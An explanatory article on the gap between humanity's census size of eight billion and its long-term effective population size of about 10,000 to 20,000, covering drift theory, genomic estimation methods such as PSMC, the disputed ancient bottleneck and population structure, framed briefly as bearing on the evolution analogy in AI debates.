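# Census Size and Effective Population Size in Modern Humans

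## What do census size and effective population size measure?

The census size of a population, N, is the number of individuals alive at a given time. The effective population size, Ne, is the size of an idealised population that would undergo the same amount of random genetic change as the real one. More than eight billion people are alive, but they have as much genetic diversity as an idealised population of roughly 10,000 to 20,000 breeding individuals. The human census size is therefore about 400,000 to 800,000 times the effective size.

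The gap between census size and effective size bears on a dispute about artificial intelligence. According to the evolution analogy, the relation between natural selection and human goals is evidence about the relation between AI training and AI goals. Some writers on AI cite the growth of the human population as proof that evolution's design of human minds worked, and therefore expect that training can produce systems that serve the aims they were trained for. Others draw the opposite lesson from the same history. Most arguments in this debate rely on head counts and do not mention effective size, so any relevance it has is an inference from population genetics.

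### Alleles, generations and drift

An allele is one version of the DNA sequence at a given place in the genome. Each person has two copies of most of the genome, one from each parent, so N people hold 2N copies of a typical gene. An allele's frequency is its share of those copies.

Geneticists count time in generations. *Generation Length* (Allendorf and Ryman, 2026) defines the length of a generation as the average age of parents when their offspring are born. For humans, it gives 23.2 years for mothers and 30.7 for fathers, or about 27 years overall.

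Allele frequencies change from one generation to the next even when no allele helps or harms its carriers, because some people have more children than others by luck, and each parent passes on only one of their two copies of each gene to a given child. This random change is called genetic drift. *Effective population size and patterns of molecular evolution and variation* (Charlesworth, 2009) describes the offspring generation as a random sample of the parents' genes, so allele frequencies in the offspring can differ from those in the parents.

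Geneticists usually measure the strength of drift in a population by comparing it with a Wright-Fisher population, a model named after Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher. This population has a constant number N of individuals, who all reproduce at the same time and then die. The next generation forms by 2N random draws from the parents' gene copies. Each copy is equally likely to be drawn and is replaced after each draw, so it can leave several descendants or none. There is no migration, mutation or selection. The number of copies of an allele in the next generation therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 2N tosses of a coin whose probability of landing heads equals the allele's current frequency.

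If an allele is at 50% in a Wright-Fisher population of 10 people, drawing the next generation's 20 gene copies is like tossing a fair coin 20 times. The standard deviation of the new frequency is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 20, or about 11 percentage points, and the frequency ends up below 40% or above 60% roughly one time in four. With 10,000 people there are 20,000 tosses, so the standard deviation is only about a third of a percentage point, and the new frequency is between 49.3% and 50.7% about 95% of the time.

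Drift does not tend to return an allele to its earlier frequency. If the allele moves to 60%, the next round of draws starts from 60%, and the frequency keeps changing at random until it reaches 0% or 100%. Without new mutations, it stays there.

### Wright's effective size

A convenient measure of the variation that remains is heterozygosity, here the chance that two gene copies drawn at random are different alleles. An allele at 50% with one alternative gives a heterozygosity of 0.5, the maximum for two alleles. Its expected decline takes one step to derive. Pick two copies in the offspring generation. With probability 1/(2N) both descend from the same parental copy, in which case they are identical. Otherwise they descend from two different parental copies, and differ as often as two such copies did before. So each generation of drift multiplies expected heterozygosity by 1 − 1/(2N), and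 after t generations

H(t) = H(0) × (1 − 1/(2N))^t

where H(0) is the heterozygosity at the start.

Applied to an allele that starts at 50%, the formula gives very different timescales:

| Size of the Wright-Fisher population | Expected heterozygosity after 20 generations (start: 0.50) | Generations until half of it is gone | The same in years, at 27 years a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | about 14 | about 360 |
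| 10,000 | 0.4995 | about 13,900 | about 370,000 |
| 8 billion | 0.50 | about 11 billion | about 300 billion |

Fisher calculated the rate at which variation decays before Wright did, but his 1922 figure of 1/(4n) per generation, where n is the number of individuals, was wrong. According to *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, Wright assumed the same model, found 1/(2n), and struggled to find the source of the discrepancy. Fisher recognised his mistake after they corresponded about it.

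*Evolution in Mendelian Populations* (1931) published Wright's result and adapted it to real populations, in which parents do not have equal chances of leaving offspring. Wright kept the formula but replaced N with an "effective" number, Ne, chosen so that the formula gives the population's actual rate of drift. Strictly speaking, the rate of drift therefore determines Ne, rather than the reverse. A population that loses heterozygosity at 1/(2Ne) per generation has effective size Ne, however many individuals it contains.

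Effective size can be much smaller than census size. In *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring*, Mergeay, Gargiulo and colleagues (2026) recount Wright's calculation for a breed of nearly 700 horses. He inferred an effective size of only about two dozen from the rate at which inbreeding rose in the pedigree. The effective size was so small mainly because breeders favoured a few popular stallions.

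A 1956 laboratory experiment shows the same thing. The geneticist Buri kept more than 100 small populations of fruit flies, bred each generation of each population from 8 males and 8 females, and followed two apparently neutral versions of an eye-colour gene for about 20 generations. The frequencies spread apart across the populations as the theory predicts, but faster than they would in ideal populations of 16. Accounts of the experiment give the effective size as 9 or 11.5.

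One can also compute Ne without looking at any genes, from the number of potential parents and how unequally they reproduce. Waples (2024), in *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation*, gives a good approximation for a population of constant size:

Ne / N ≈ 2 / (1 + φ)

Here φ is the variance in the number of offspring per parent divided by the mean. When reproduction is random, φ is about 1, so Ne is about equal to N. If 100 parents have an average of two offspring each, with a variance of 5, φ is 2.5 and Ne is 57.

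Waples counts only adults in the N of this ratio, because including the young can change the ratio greatly in species where few of them survive. The figure of eight billion people includes children. Excluding them would narrow the gap between human census size and effective size somewhat, but by far less than the factor that needs explaining.

### Three kinds of effective size

Drift has several effects, and each of them can serve to define Ne.

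The inbreeding effective size is based on the probability that two gene copies in the offspring generation came from the same parent. The variance effective size is based on the random spread in allele frequency. In a Wright-Fisher population, the frequency of an allele that starts at p has a variance of p(1 − p)/(2N) after one generation, and the variance effective size is the value of N that gives the variance in the real population. The coalescent effective size is based on how many generations back two gene copies trace to a single ancestral copy, an event called coalescence. In an ideal population, the probability of coalescence is 1/(2N) in each generation, so the average wait is 2N generations. The coalescent effective size is the value of N that matches the waits in the real population.

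In a stable Wright-Fisher population, the inbreeding, variance and coalescent sizes measure the same process, because the same 2N draws produce the shared descent, the random spread and the waiting times. In *On the eigenvalue effective size of structured populations*, Hössjer (2014) adds the eigenvalue effective size, defined by the long-run rate at which alleles reach 0% or 100%. It agrees with the inbreeding and variance sizes in the Wright-Fisher model. In large populations, it also agrees with the coalescent size wherever one exists.

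The inbreeding and variance effective sizes differ when a population grows or shrinks. Suppose 100 parents with equal chances produce 300 children. Any two gene copies among the children have a 1 in 100 chance of coming from the same parent, regardless of the number of children, so the inbreeding effective size is 100. The random change in allele frequency depends on the number of gene copies drawn from the parents, which is 600 for 300 children, so the variance effective size is 300. In a shrinking population, the inbreeding effective size is the larger of the two.

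The coalescent effective size of that population would hardly change. With an effective size of 10,000, two gene copies trace back to a common ancestor 20,000 generations ago on average, or about 540,000 years in humans. Even a hundred generations of growth is a small part of that span. This is why geneticists also call the coalescent size the long-term effective size. For humans, it reflects roughly the last million years. The recent effective size, which describes drift over periods from the last few generations to the last few hundred, can be very different in a population that has just expanded.

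Mergeay and colleagues complain that many publications say just "effective population size" without specifying which kind, and that even conservation geneticists get confused. In their view, no single statistic is "the" Ne unless a population has been isolated for its whole history and new mutations balance the genetic variation lost to drift. The human figure of 10,000 to 20,000 is a long-term effective size, so comparing it with today's census size means comparing the deep past with the present.

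### From genetic diversity to effective size

Nobody can observe drift over a million years, so geneticists infer the long-term effective size from the diversity that it left behind. The relation they use is

π ≈ 4 × Ne × μ

Nucleotide diversity (π) is the average share of DNA positions at which two randomly chosen genome copies differ. The mutation rate (μ) is the chance that a given position changes from parent to child. Ne is the long-term effective population size.

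The 4 comes from the waiting time for coalescence. At any given position, two genome copies had their common ancestor 2Ne generations ago on average. Mutations have accumulated along both lines of descent since then, for a total of 4Ne generations, and each generation adds a difference with probability μ. With illustrative round numbers, an Ne of 1,000 and a mutation rate of one in 100 million give a diversity of 0.00004, or one difference in every 25,000 positions. An Ne ten times as large would give one in 2,500.

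The formula is an approximation, because a position that mutates twice still counts as at most one difference. In a standard model where every mutation creates a new allele, the exact expected heterozygosity is 4Neμ / (1 + 4Neμ). For single DNA positions, 4Neμ is usually so small that the two formulas give nearly the same value.

Rearranging the relation gives Ne ≈ π / (4μ). Geneticists can measure π from the DNA of living people, but they need a separate estimate of μ. If the true mutation rate is half the assumed one, the true Ne is twice the estimate. The relation also assumes that the mutations are neutral, that the population is isolated, and that it has had time to reach a balance between mutation and drift. Even a little migration between groups makes the diversity within one group reflect the effective size of the wider population instead of the group's own.

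Selection at one place in the genome also changes the diversity of neutral DNA nearby. Some geneticists describe this as an Ne that varies along the genome. Waples objects to that usage in an earlier essay, *What Is Ne, Anyway?*, because it confuses drift with other forces. The disagreement is largely about words, but it matters in practice because an Ne estimated from diversity reflects nearby selection as well as drift, and so may have no simple relation to how many individuals were alive.

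### What effective size is not

Ne is measured in ideal individuals, who all have the same chance of leaving offspring. No real population consists of such individuals, so the figure of 10,000 does not mean that only 10,000 humans were alive at some time. Wright's horses, for example, had an effective size of about two dozen, although there were nearly 700 of them. A species with a low Ne may have gone through a bottleneck, a period of very low numbers, but a low Ne alone does not establish that it did.

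Ne also differs from the number of individuals who have offspring, and *What Is Ne, Anyway?* lists equating the two among common misconceptions. In a population of 100 potential parents who average two offspring each, random reproduction leaves 13 or 14 with no offspring, so about 86 are parents, while Ne is 100. If every individual has exactly two offspring, all 100 are parents and Ne is close to 200. If the variance in offspring number is five times the mean, Ne drops to 33, and about 38 are parents in simulations. The number of parents can therefore be above or below Ne, depending on how evenly people reproduce. In humans today the two numbers are very different, since far more than 20,000 people have children.

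Ne also does not measure how well a species is doing. It can be used to rank populations by how fast they lose diversity only if their generations are equally long. Allendorf and Ryman describe a study of moose hunting rules in Sweden that modelled herds of 100 adults. Protecting calves gave a larger effective size than allowing hunters to shoot only calves. But it also shortened the generations, so the herd with the larger Ne would lose heterozygosity nearly twice as fast per year.

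Effective size also doesn't fully measure genetic variation. Allendorf, Hössjer and Ryman (2024), in *What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?*, point out that Ne predicts heterozygosity, but that the number of different alleles in a population at equilibrium also depends on census size. Two populations with the same Ne can lose alleles at very different rates. A species with a low Ne and a very large N may therefore have many more alleles than expected from its Ne alone.

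Conservationists treat a low Ne as a warning. The global biodiversity framework that countries adopted in 2022 has an indicator for the share of populations with an effective size above 500. Mergeay and colleagues explain that isolated populations above this level are generally large enough to keep their capacity to evolve. This indicator refers to recent Ne, which helps to predict how much diversity a population will lose. Waples considers the long-term effective size less relevant to conservation.

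Natural selection favours what writers in the AI debate call inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the spread of an organism's genes through itself and its relatives. Humans mostly pursue it through proxies, which are drives such as hunger or sexual desire that evolved because following them tended to spread genes. Neither N nor Ne measures inclusive genetic fitness directly, because both describe the population as a whole, while fitness differences arise between members of the same population.

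## How small is the human effective population size, and how do we know?

Human nucleotide diversity is about 0.001, or one difference in every 1,000 DNA positions, and the mutation rate is about 1.25 in 100 million per position per generation. With these values, the formula Ne ≈ π / (4μ) gives:

Ne ≈ 0.001 / (4 × 0.0000000125) = 20,000

Geneticists commonly used a mutation rate of 2.5 in 100 million until the early 2010s. At that rate, the same diversity gives an effective size of 10,000, which is much of the reason both figures circulate. *Inference of human population history from individual whole-genome sequences* (Li and Durbin, 2011) used the older rate because it agrees with rates averaged over millions of years of primate evolution, but acknowledged that the present rate might be lower. Comparisons of children's genomes with their parents' have since pointed to about half the older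 rate, and *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* (Cousins, Scally and Durbin, 2025) used 1.25 in 100 million.

Diversity also varies between people. The table applies both mutation rates to five of the genomes that Li and Durbin analysed.

| Genome | Differences per 1,000 positions between the person's two copies | Ne at the newer mutation rate | Ne at the older mutation rate |
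|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba man (West Africa) | 1.01 | 20,300 | 10,100 |
| Second Yoruba man | 1.05 | 21,000 | 10,500 |
| European | 0.79 | 15,800 | 7,900 |
| Korean man | 0.69 | 13,800 | 6,900 |
| Chinese man | 0.69 | 13,900 | 6,900 |

The two East Asian values are slightly too low, since Li and Durbin assumed that the sequencing had missed 10% of the differences in the Korean genome and 5% in the Chinese one. Correcting for this raises both to around 15,000 at the newer rate. Cousins and colleagues studied one person from each of 26 populations around the world. They used a diversity of 0.0008, which is close to the average across those populations and corresponds to an Ne of 16,000.

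The range of 10,000 to 20,000 mostly reflects which mutation rate one uses and whose genome one measures. Neither choice could bring the estimate near eight billion, because an Ne that large would require a mutation rate hundreds of thousands of times lower than the one observed.

### Estimates before whole genomes

Geneticists reached similar figures long before they could sequence a whole genome. In 1972 John Haigh and John Maynard Smith argued that if the variation in human proteins was neutral, the human population must have been small in the fairly recent past. Later researchers compared short stretches of DNA. BioNumbers' *Effective Human Population Size according to beta globin nuclear genetic data* lists an estimate of 10,000, based on a region of about 3,000 positions around one of the genes for haemoglobin. The researchers built a family tree from 326 copies of the region from nine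 populations in Africa, Asia and Europe.

A single gene is weak evidence, because the age of its common ancestor depends heavily on luck. Many genes together give stronger evidence and can show whether one constant population size explains them all. In 1993 Naoyuki Takahata proposed that the effective size of the human lineage had fallen about tenfold, to 10,000, during the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage*, a later paper from his group, explains the reasoning with samples of 60 copies of each gene. If Ne had always been 10,000, the copies should have a common ancestor older than two million years for only 2% of genes, but they did for 19%. With a constant Ne of 100,000, they should have had one that old for nearly all genes. The best fit with a single sudden drop, from 100,000 to 10,000, put the drop about 980,000 years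 ago.

The calculation assumes that people mated at random across the whole population. If they had instead lived in separate groups for a long time, their descendants would also have very old common ancestors. This possibility affects almost every later estimate of ancient population size.

### Reading population history from one person's DNA

The diversity formula gives a single effective size for roughly the last million years. Li and Durbin instead used the pairwise sequentially Markovian coalescent (PSMC) to estimate how the effective size had changed over time from only one person's DNA.

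When eggs and sperm form, recombination swaps segments between a parent's two genome copies. Over many generations, this has cut the genome into hundreds of thousands of stretches, and a person's two copies can trace back to a different common ancestor in each one. In one stretch, that ancestor may have lived 20,000 generations ago, and in the next, 80,000. At the newer mutation rate, the two copies would differ at about one in every 2,000 positions in the first stretch and one in every 500 in the second. The density of differences therefore shows roughly how long ago the common ancestor of each stretch lived.

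The number of differences in a stretch is only a rough guide to the age of its common ancestor, because a short stretch may contain one difference or none, and nobody knows in advance where one stretch ends and the next begins. PSMC deals with this through a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that infers a series of unobserved states from a series of noisy observations. Li and Durbin divided the genome into bins of 100 positions and recorded whether each bin contained a difference. The unobserved state is the age of the common ancestor at that bin, sorted into a limited number of time intervals. The model specifies how likely a difference is at each age and how likely the age is to change from one bin to the next, which can happen only where recombination occurred in the past.

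The last step turns ages into population sizes, using the 1/(2Ne) chance that two copies coalesce in a given generation. Suppose that, of the stretches whose copies had not coalesced by 10,000 generations ago, 5% did so within the 1,000 generations before that. This is a rate of about 1 in 20,000 per generation, so Ne was about 10,000 at the time. Repeating the calculation for each interval gives a curve of Ne through time. Because the estimated ages also depend on the assumed sizes, the program starts from a constant population size and re-estimates everything repeatedly. In Li and Durbin's data, the values settled within 20 rounds.

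The curves for all the populations were very similar between 1.5 million and 150,000 years ago. The effective size of the European and East Asian populations peaked at about 13,500 around 150,000 years ago and fell to about 1,200 between 40,000 and 20,000 years ago. The Yoruba curve fell less, from a peak of 16,100 to 5,700 about 50,000 years ago. These figures use the older mutation rate. Halving that rate doubles every size and date, so the low point outside Africa becomes about 2,400, between 80,000 and 40,000 years ago.

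Other African genomes give higher curves. *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* applied PSMC to 14 genomes, including two from Ju/'hoansi people of southern Africa. The Ju/'hoansi effective size never fell below 74% of its earlier peak, while the European and Asian curves dropped to 9% and 8% of theirs. In *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes*, Jakobsson, Bernhardsson and colleagues (2026) used a related method on DNA from ancient skeletons. They estimated an effective size of up to about 30,000 around 200,000 years ago, similar to that of other African groups. This is above the usual range, but it describes one period at the top of the curve, while the diversity formula averages over the whole curve.

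### Where the method loses resolution

Li and Durbin tested PSMC on simulated DNA, for which they knew the true history. It worked well for times between about 20,000 and three million years ago. Outside this window, the estimates become erratic because the present genome retains too few recombination events. PSMC therefore has almost no power to estimate population size in the period when farming began and the population grew rapidly. Schiffels and Durbin (2014) partly fixed this with the multiple sequentially Markovian coalescent, or MSMC. It uses several people's genomes and looks for the first coalescence between any two of the copies, which tends to be more recent than that of a particular pair. *Not Just Ne Ne-More*, a review of these methods, reports that MSMC typically takes up to eight genomes, and that a simpler and more powerful successor, MSMC2, runs PSMC on every possible pair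 of copies.

PSMC also blurs sudden changes in population size. Li and Durbin simulated a population that fell instantly from 12,000 to 1,200 100,000 years ago, and PSMC spread the fall over several tens of thousands of years. A smooth decline in a PSMC curve may therefore have been a crash, and a short crash might barely show.

Methods based on different features of the same DNA can also disagree, so an inferred population history can fit the feature used to build it and still be wrong. PSMC uses the spacing of differences along a genome. Another family of methods uses the site frequency spectrum, which is a count of how many variants appear on one genome copy in a sample, how many on two copies, and so on. Beichman, Phung and Lohmueller (2017), in *Comparison of Single Genome and Allele Frequency Data Reveals Discordant Demographic Histories*, compared published human histories from both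 families. Gutenkunst (2026), in *Two blind spots in the demographic inference of human origins*, points out that none of the models tested in the 2017 paper could reproduce a third feature of the data, the rate at which associations between neighbouring variants fade with distance.

### A million years ago: the evidence from Alu insertions

Huff, Xing and colleagues (2010), in *Mobile elements reveal small population size in the ancient ancestors*, looked for the oldest parts of the genome to find out whether humans had ever had a much larger effective size. They used Alu elements, short pieces of DNA that occasionally copy themselves into a new place. These insertions are rare, but the longer two copies of a stretch of DNA have been separate, the more likely it is that one has gained an insertion the other lacks. An insertion found on only one of two genome copies therefore suggests that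 the DNA around it is old.

In a simple model, a region with a rare insertion is on average twice as old as the rest of the genome. The time T until two copies coalesce averages 2Ne generations and is roughly exponentially distributed, so the average of T² is twice the square of the average of T. The chance that a rare insertion occurred is proportional to T, so regions with an insertion tend to have longer coalescence times. Their average is the average of T² divided by the average of T, or 4Ne generations. We can therefore use these regions to study an earlier period than we can with most of the genome.

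Huff and colleagues compared the human reference genome with that of the geneticist Craig Venter and estimated the age of the DNA around the insertions from its density of single-position differences. According to The Scientist's *Ancient humans more diverse?*, much of this DNA was older than it would have been if Ne had always been 10,000. The best explanation was that Ne was nearly twice as large, an estimated 18,500, before about 1.2 million years ago.

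This estimate of 18,500 is much lower than the 100,000 that Takahata's group assumed for the same period, and Huff had expected more because early humans lived on several continents. Some reports of the study drew dramatic conclusions. Scientific American's *Endangered Species* described humans of the time as "extremely close to extinction" and gave a total population of 55,500 at most. That total is three times the effective size, so it depends on an assumed ratio of census to effective size. And because 18,500 is larger than the 10,000 usually quoted for later humans, it is hard to read as evidence of a near-extinction a million years ago.

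### Humans and the other great apes

An effective size of 18,500 was not unusual for an ape. Hopkin's *1 Million Years B.C* compared it with effective sizes of 21,000 for chimpanzees and 25,000 for gorillas, but wrongly presented all three as head counts.

Humans differ from other great apes in census size. Perhaps a few hundred thousand chimpanzees and a similar number of gorillas are alive today, so their census sizes are on the order of ten times their effective sizes. For humans the ratio is at least 400,000. In 2013, Prado-Martinez and colleagues sequenced 79 apes and found that humans are among the least genetically diverse great apes. Orangutans, western lowland gorillas and central African chimpanzees are considerably more diverse than humans, while bonobos and western chimpanzees have about as little diversity as people outside Africa.

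This ranking fits a past in which our ancestors were not especially common, but it would be very strange if effective size followed present census size.

### The disputed bottleneck 900,000 years ago

In *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people. They concluded that the ancestral human population fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed that small for about 117,000 years.

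Their tool, FitCoal, infers population history from the site frequency spectrum, which is the number of variants found on one copy in the sample, on two copies, and so on. If a population has constant size, mates randomly and is not under selection, there should be half as many variants on two copies as on one, a third as many on three, and so on. Changes in population size distort this pattern. FitCoal calculates the spectrum that each candidate history would produce and selects the history whose spectrum best matches the observed one.

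A bottleneck of 117,000 years would have lasted about 4,300 generations, at 27 years each. If we treat 1,280 as an effective size, two gene copies whose lineages were still separate when traced back to the bottleneck would have had about an 82% chance of coalescing within it. But many pairs have a common ancestor more recent than the bottleneck, which would not have affected them. If the effective size since then has been 10,000 to 20,000, the lineages of two copies would still be separate at the bottleneck in only a fifth to a half of the genome, and the rest would provide no evidence about whether the bottleneck happened.

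Archaeologists doubted the bottleneck from the start, pointing to sites from the same period across Africa and Eurasia. In a commentary quoted by Popular Archaeology, Nick Ashton and Chris Stringer wrote that if humans were so widespread, the cause of the bottleneck must have had limited or short-lived effects on other human lineages. The sites count against a worldwide collapse, but they don't refute the genetic claim, because the people who left those tools and fossils need not be ancestors of anyone alive.

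The statistical objections are more serious. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, argue that the bottleneck is probably an artefact of the method. When they gave FitCoal the site frequency spectrum expected from a history of smooth changes in size, it still produced a sharp bottleneck. They also note that the signal appears only in African populations, although an event 900,000 years ago should have affected the ancestors of everyone alive. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because populations outside Africa went through a later bottleneck, and Gutenkunst explains that events before a bottleneck are almost invisible in the spectrum.

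In *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, Cousins and Durvasula (2025) found that a randomly mating population without the bottleneck fits the real data better than Hu and colleagues' history with it. This result is harder to explain away, because the main evidence for the bottleneck was a good fit to the spectrum.

More work followed in 2025 and 2026. Gutenkunst describes simulations by Omarjee and colleagues in which FitCoal did well overall but could produce false ancient bottlenecks. He also reports that Jonathan Terhorst found little support for a dramatic ancient bottleneck in an analysis that combined the site frequency spectrum with coalescence times and the associations between neighbouring variants. The FitCoal team replied in July 2026. According to Gutenkunst, they attribute Deng and colleagues' result to how the test was run, argue that one scenario of ancient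 population structure would not have produced a false bottleneck, and cite fossil evidence in their favour.

The question is still open, but the figure of 1,280 has poor support. Adding more genomes of living people would not help much, because the accuracy of methods based on the spectrum improves only slowly with the number of variants. A successful prediction about some feature of the DNA that FitCoal did not use would help more. The dispute hardly affects the long-term effective size of 10,000 to 20,000, because that number follows from the diversity people have now, whether their ancestors went through one severe bottleneck or were never very numerous.

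### When separate groups look like a change in size

FitCoal and PSMC both assume panmixia, meaning that everyone in the ancestral population was equally likely to mate with everyone else. But human ancestors very probably lived in groups that separated, sometimes for a very long time, and later mixed again. This population structure can look exactly like a change in population size.

Suppose two groups of 5,000, each constant in size, merged after a long time apart to form a population of 10,000. Two gene copies traced back past the merger fall in the same group half the time, where they coalesce with probability 1 in 10,000 per generation. Otherwise they fall in different groups and cannot coalesce. The average rate is therefore 1 in 20,000 at first, and a method that assumes panmixia correctly gives an Ne of 10,000.

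Further back in time, the estimate becomes inaccurate. Pairs in the same group gradually coalesce and drop out of the calculation, so a growing share of the remaining pairs are in different groups. By 10,000 generations before the merger, only about 27% of the remaining pairs are in the same group. The average rate of coalescence has fallen to about 1 in 37,000, and the estimated Ne has risen to nearly 19,000, although neither group is any larger. Earlier still, before the groups first separated, all pairs can coalesce again and the estimate drops. The resulting curve has a large hump that does not reflect any real increase in population size.

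Mazet, Rodríguez and colleagues (2015) applied this argument to human history in *On the importance of being structured*. Cousins and colleagues state the strongest form of the theoretical result. For any history of changing size in a panmictic population, there is a history with structure and no changes in size that gives exactly the same coalescence rates for pairs of gene copies, so data on those rates alone cannot distinguish the two.

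Li and Durbin's curves show a higher effective size between about 60,000 and 250,000 years ago, and they suggested population structure as a possible cause. *Dating genomic variants and shared ancestry in population-scale sequencing data*, which estimates the ages of individual variants, also found less coalescence around 5,000 to 8,000 generations ago and gave ancient structure within Africa as a potential explanation. There was some direct evidence for ancient mixing even before whole genomes were available. *Possible Ancestral Structure in Human Populations* (Plagnol and Wall, 2006) estimated that archaic groups had contributed at least 5% of the ancestry of both a European and a West African population.

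Cousins and colleagues extended PSMC to get more information out of a single genome. Population structure and changes in population size can produce the same overall distribution of coalescence times, but they differ in how the times of neighbouring stretches of the genome are related. Their method, cobraa, uses this difference to fit a history in which an ancestral population splits into two, A and B, which stay apart and later merge.

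On data simulated from a panmictic history, the model with structure fit no better than the one without it. On each of the 26 human genomes, it fit much better. The best estimate is that A and B separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged about 300,000 years ago, with A contributing roughly 80% of the ancestry of everyone alive today and B roughly 20%. Ordinary PSMC, run on DNA simulated from this history, produced curves that closely resembled those it gives for real people, so the real curves are what we would expect if the history with two populations were true.

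The result has some independent support. The stretches of DNA that cobraa traces to A are closer to the genomes of Neanderthals and Denisovans, two extinct human groups, than the stretches it traces to B are. Cousins and colleagues had not used those genomes to fit the model. The method also found little evidence of deep structure in the parti-coloured bat, so it does not find such structure everywhere.

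Its size estimates are less certain. Cousins and colleagues had to assume a constant size for B, which they estimated on average at about 39,200, because the data could not separate changes in B from changes in A. They also found a sharp bottleneck in A just after the two populations separated. This bottleneck came about half a million years before the one Hu and colleagues proposed and affected only one of the two populations, so it does not confirm their claim.

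Other researchers agree that human ancestry has deep structure but disagree about its form. Ragsdale and colleagues proposed in 2023 that two populations separated about 1.7 million years ago and kept exchanging genes for much of the time afterwards. Cobraa cannot represent continuous exchange, and the Ragsdale model holds each population's size constant, so nobody has compared the two histories directly. Gutenkunst recommends fitting rival models to the same data. He cites a 2026 study by Alexander Mackintosh that did this with three models (panmixia, a single episode of mixing, and continuous migration) and rejected panmixia. DNA from Africans who lived during the period would help most, but it survives poorly in the African climate, so geneticists work mainly from the genomes of much later people.

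## Why is the effective size so far below eight billion?

Most of the gap comes from recent growth. Humans have numbered in the millions for only a small part of the last million years, and the long-term effective size mainly reflects the rest of that period. If the effective size is 20,000, today's population is 400,000 times larger. Unequal reproduction, the extinction of local groups and natural selection probably account for a factor of 3 to 50, and growth for the rest.

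### Small populations dominate the average

The Population Reference Bureau, a demographic research organisation in Washington, has compiled rough estimates of the world population since prehistory. The table gives some of the figures from PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*

| Date | People alive | Generations ago, at 27 years each |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 BCE | 2 million | about 1,900 |
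| 8000 BCE | 5 million | about 370 |
| 1 CE | 300 million | about 75 |
| 1650 | 500 million | about 14 |
| 1900 | 1.7 billion | about 5 |
| 1950 | 2.5 billion | about 3 |
| 2022 | 8.0 billion | less than 1 |

The early figures are little better than guesses. PRB notes that no demographic data exist for more than 99% of human existence, and even for the Roman Empire in 14 CE, historians' estimates differ by a factor of two. But nearly all of the population's growth has clearly come since the beginning of farming, and the population has more than tripled in the last three generations.

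When a population changes in size, its effective size over a period is approximately the harmonic mean of the sizes in each generation:

1/Ne = (1/t) × (1/N₁ + 1/N₂ + … + 1/Nₜ)

Here t is the number of generations and N₁ to Nₜ are the population sizes. The rule follows from the fact that drift removes a fraction 1/(2N) of heterozygosity in each generation. The total loss depends on the sum of these fractions, and Ne is the constant size that would give the same sum. One generation with 10,000 people adds as much to the sum as 800,000 generations with eight billion.

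Suppose an ideal population had 10,000 members for 40,000 generations, then jumped to eight billion and stayed there for 400 generations, or about 10,800 years. The first period contributes 40,000/10,000 = 4 to the sum of 1/N, and the second contributes 0.00000005. The effective size is therefore 40,400/4, or 10,100. The ordinary average population size is about 79 million. Replacing eight billion with eight trillion would multiply the ordinary average by a thousand and leave the effective size at 10,100.

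In this example, everyone has the same chance of leaving offspring, so Ne equals N in every generation. Yet the ratio of the effective size, 10,100, to the final head count is about one in 800,000. Waples objects to a milder version of this comparison in conservation biology. He describes a hypothetical population with 200, 100, 30, 400 and 1,000 members in five successive generations, in which Ne is always 40% of N. Dividing the harmonic mean of Ne by the ordinary mean of N gives 11%, which he calls a statistical artefact. He recommends using harmonic means for both, or the median of the single-generation ratios. Comparing 20,000 with eight billion produces the same artefact on a far larger scale.

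Very low ratios also occur in wild animals that have recently multiplied. Hunters nearly wiped out the northern elephant seal in the 19th century, but its numbers have recovered quickly. *Genomics of post-bottleneck recovery in the northern elephant seal* estimates its current effective size at about 100 and the ratio to its census size at 0.00045, which implies about 220,000 seals. However, the seal's figure is a recent effective size and reflects one severe crash, while the human figure reflects a very long period of modest numbers.

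The result of the harmonic mean rule depends on the period one chooses. If the example included only 20,000 generations before the jump, the effective size would be 10,200, and with only 400 it would be 20,000. The rule also gives every generation equal weight, but events in the distant past affect present diversity less than recent ones do, because many pairs of gene copies have a common ancestor who lived after those events. The rule therefore predicts diversity well only when population size fluctuates quickly compared with the time gene copies take to coalesce. It also assumes that everyone belongs to one randomly mating population.

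### Why diversity lags behind growth

We can avoid choosing a period by tracking diversity directly. Each generation, mutation adds 2μ to nucleotide diversity, and drift removes a fraction 1/(2Ne) of existing diversity. In a population with an effective size of 20,000, a mutation rate of 1.25 in 100 million and a diversity of 0.001, both amounts are 0.000000025, so diversity stays constant.

If the population suddenly becomes enormous, drift almost stops, but mutation still adds only 0.000000025 to diversity per generation. After 400 generations, diversity has risen by 0.00001, or 1% of its starting value, so an effective size estimated from diversity would rise from 20,000 to 20,200. Diversity would take 40,000 generations, or over a million years, to double. At the older, higher mutation rate, 400 generations would add 2%.

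Treating drift as negligible is reasonable for the species as a whole. Even if the effective size had been only five million over the 400 generations since farming began, two gene copies would have had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of tracing back to the same ancestral copy within that time. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* also treats the expansion as too recent to affect its estimate of ancient population size.

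According to Buffalo (2021), in *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size*, a population takes a number of generations on the order of its own size to reach the balance between mutation and drift. For five million people, this would be well over 100 million years. For eight billion, the simple formula π ≈ 4Neμ fails because it gives a diversity of 400, and the share of positions that differ cannot exceed one. Buffalo also uses a more exact formula, which accounts for DNA having only four letters. It levels off at 75%, where two genome copies would be no more alike at neutral positions than two random sequences.

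### Unequal reproduction within a generation

Unequal family sizes lower the effective size in every generation, but they cannot explain much of a 400,000-fold gap. Ne/N is approximately 2/(1 + φ), where φ is the variance in the number of children divided by the mean. To account for the whole gap, the variance would have to be about 800,000 times the mean. With an average of two children per person, that would require something like 20,000 people having 800,000 children each and everyone else having none.

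Many marine animals release vast numbers of young, of which very few survive, so a few lucky parents can produce much of the next generation. Buffalo cites a ratio of effective to census size of around one in a million for the Pacific oyster. Humans cannot have nearly enough children for so few parents to contribute so much of the next generation.

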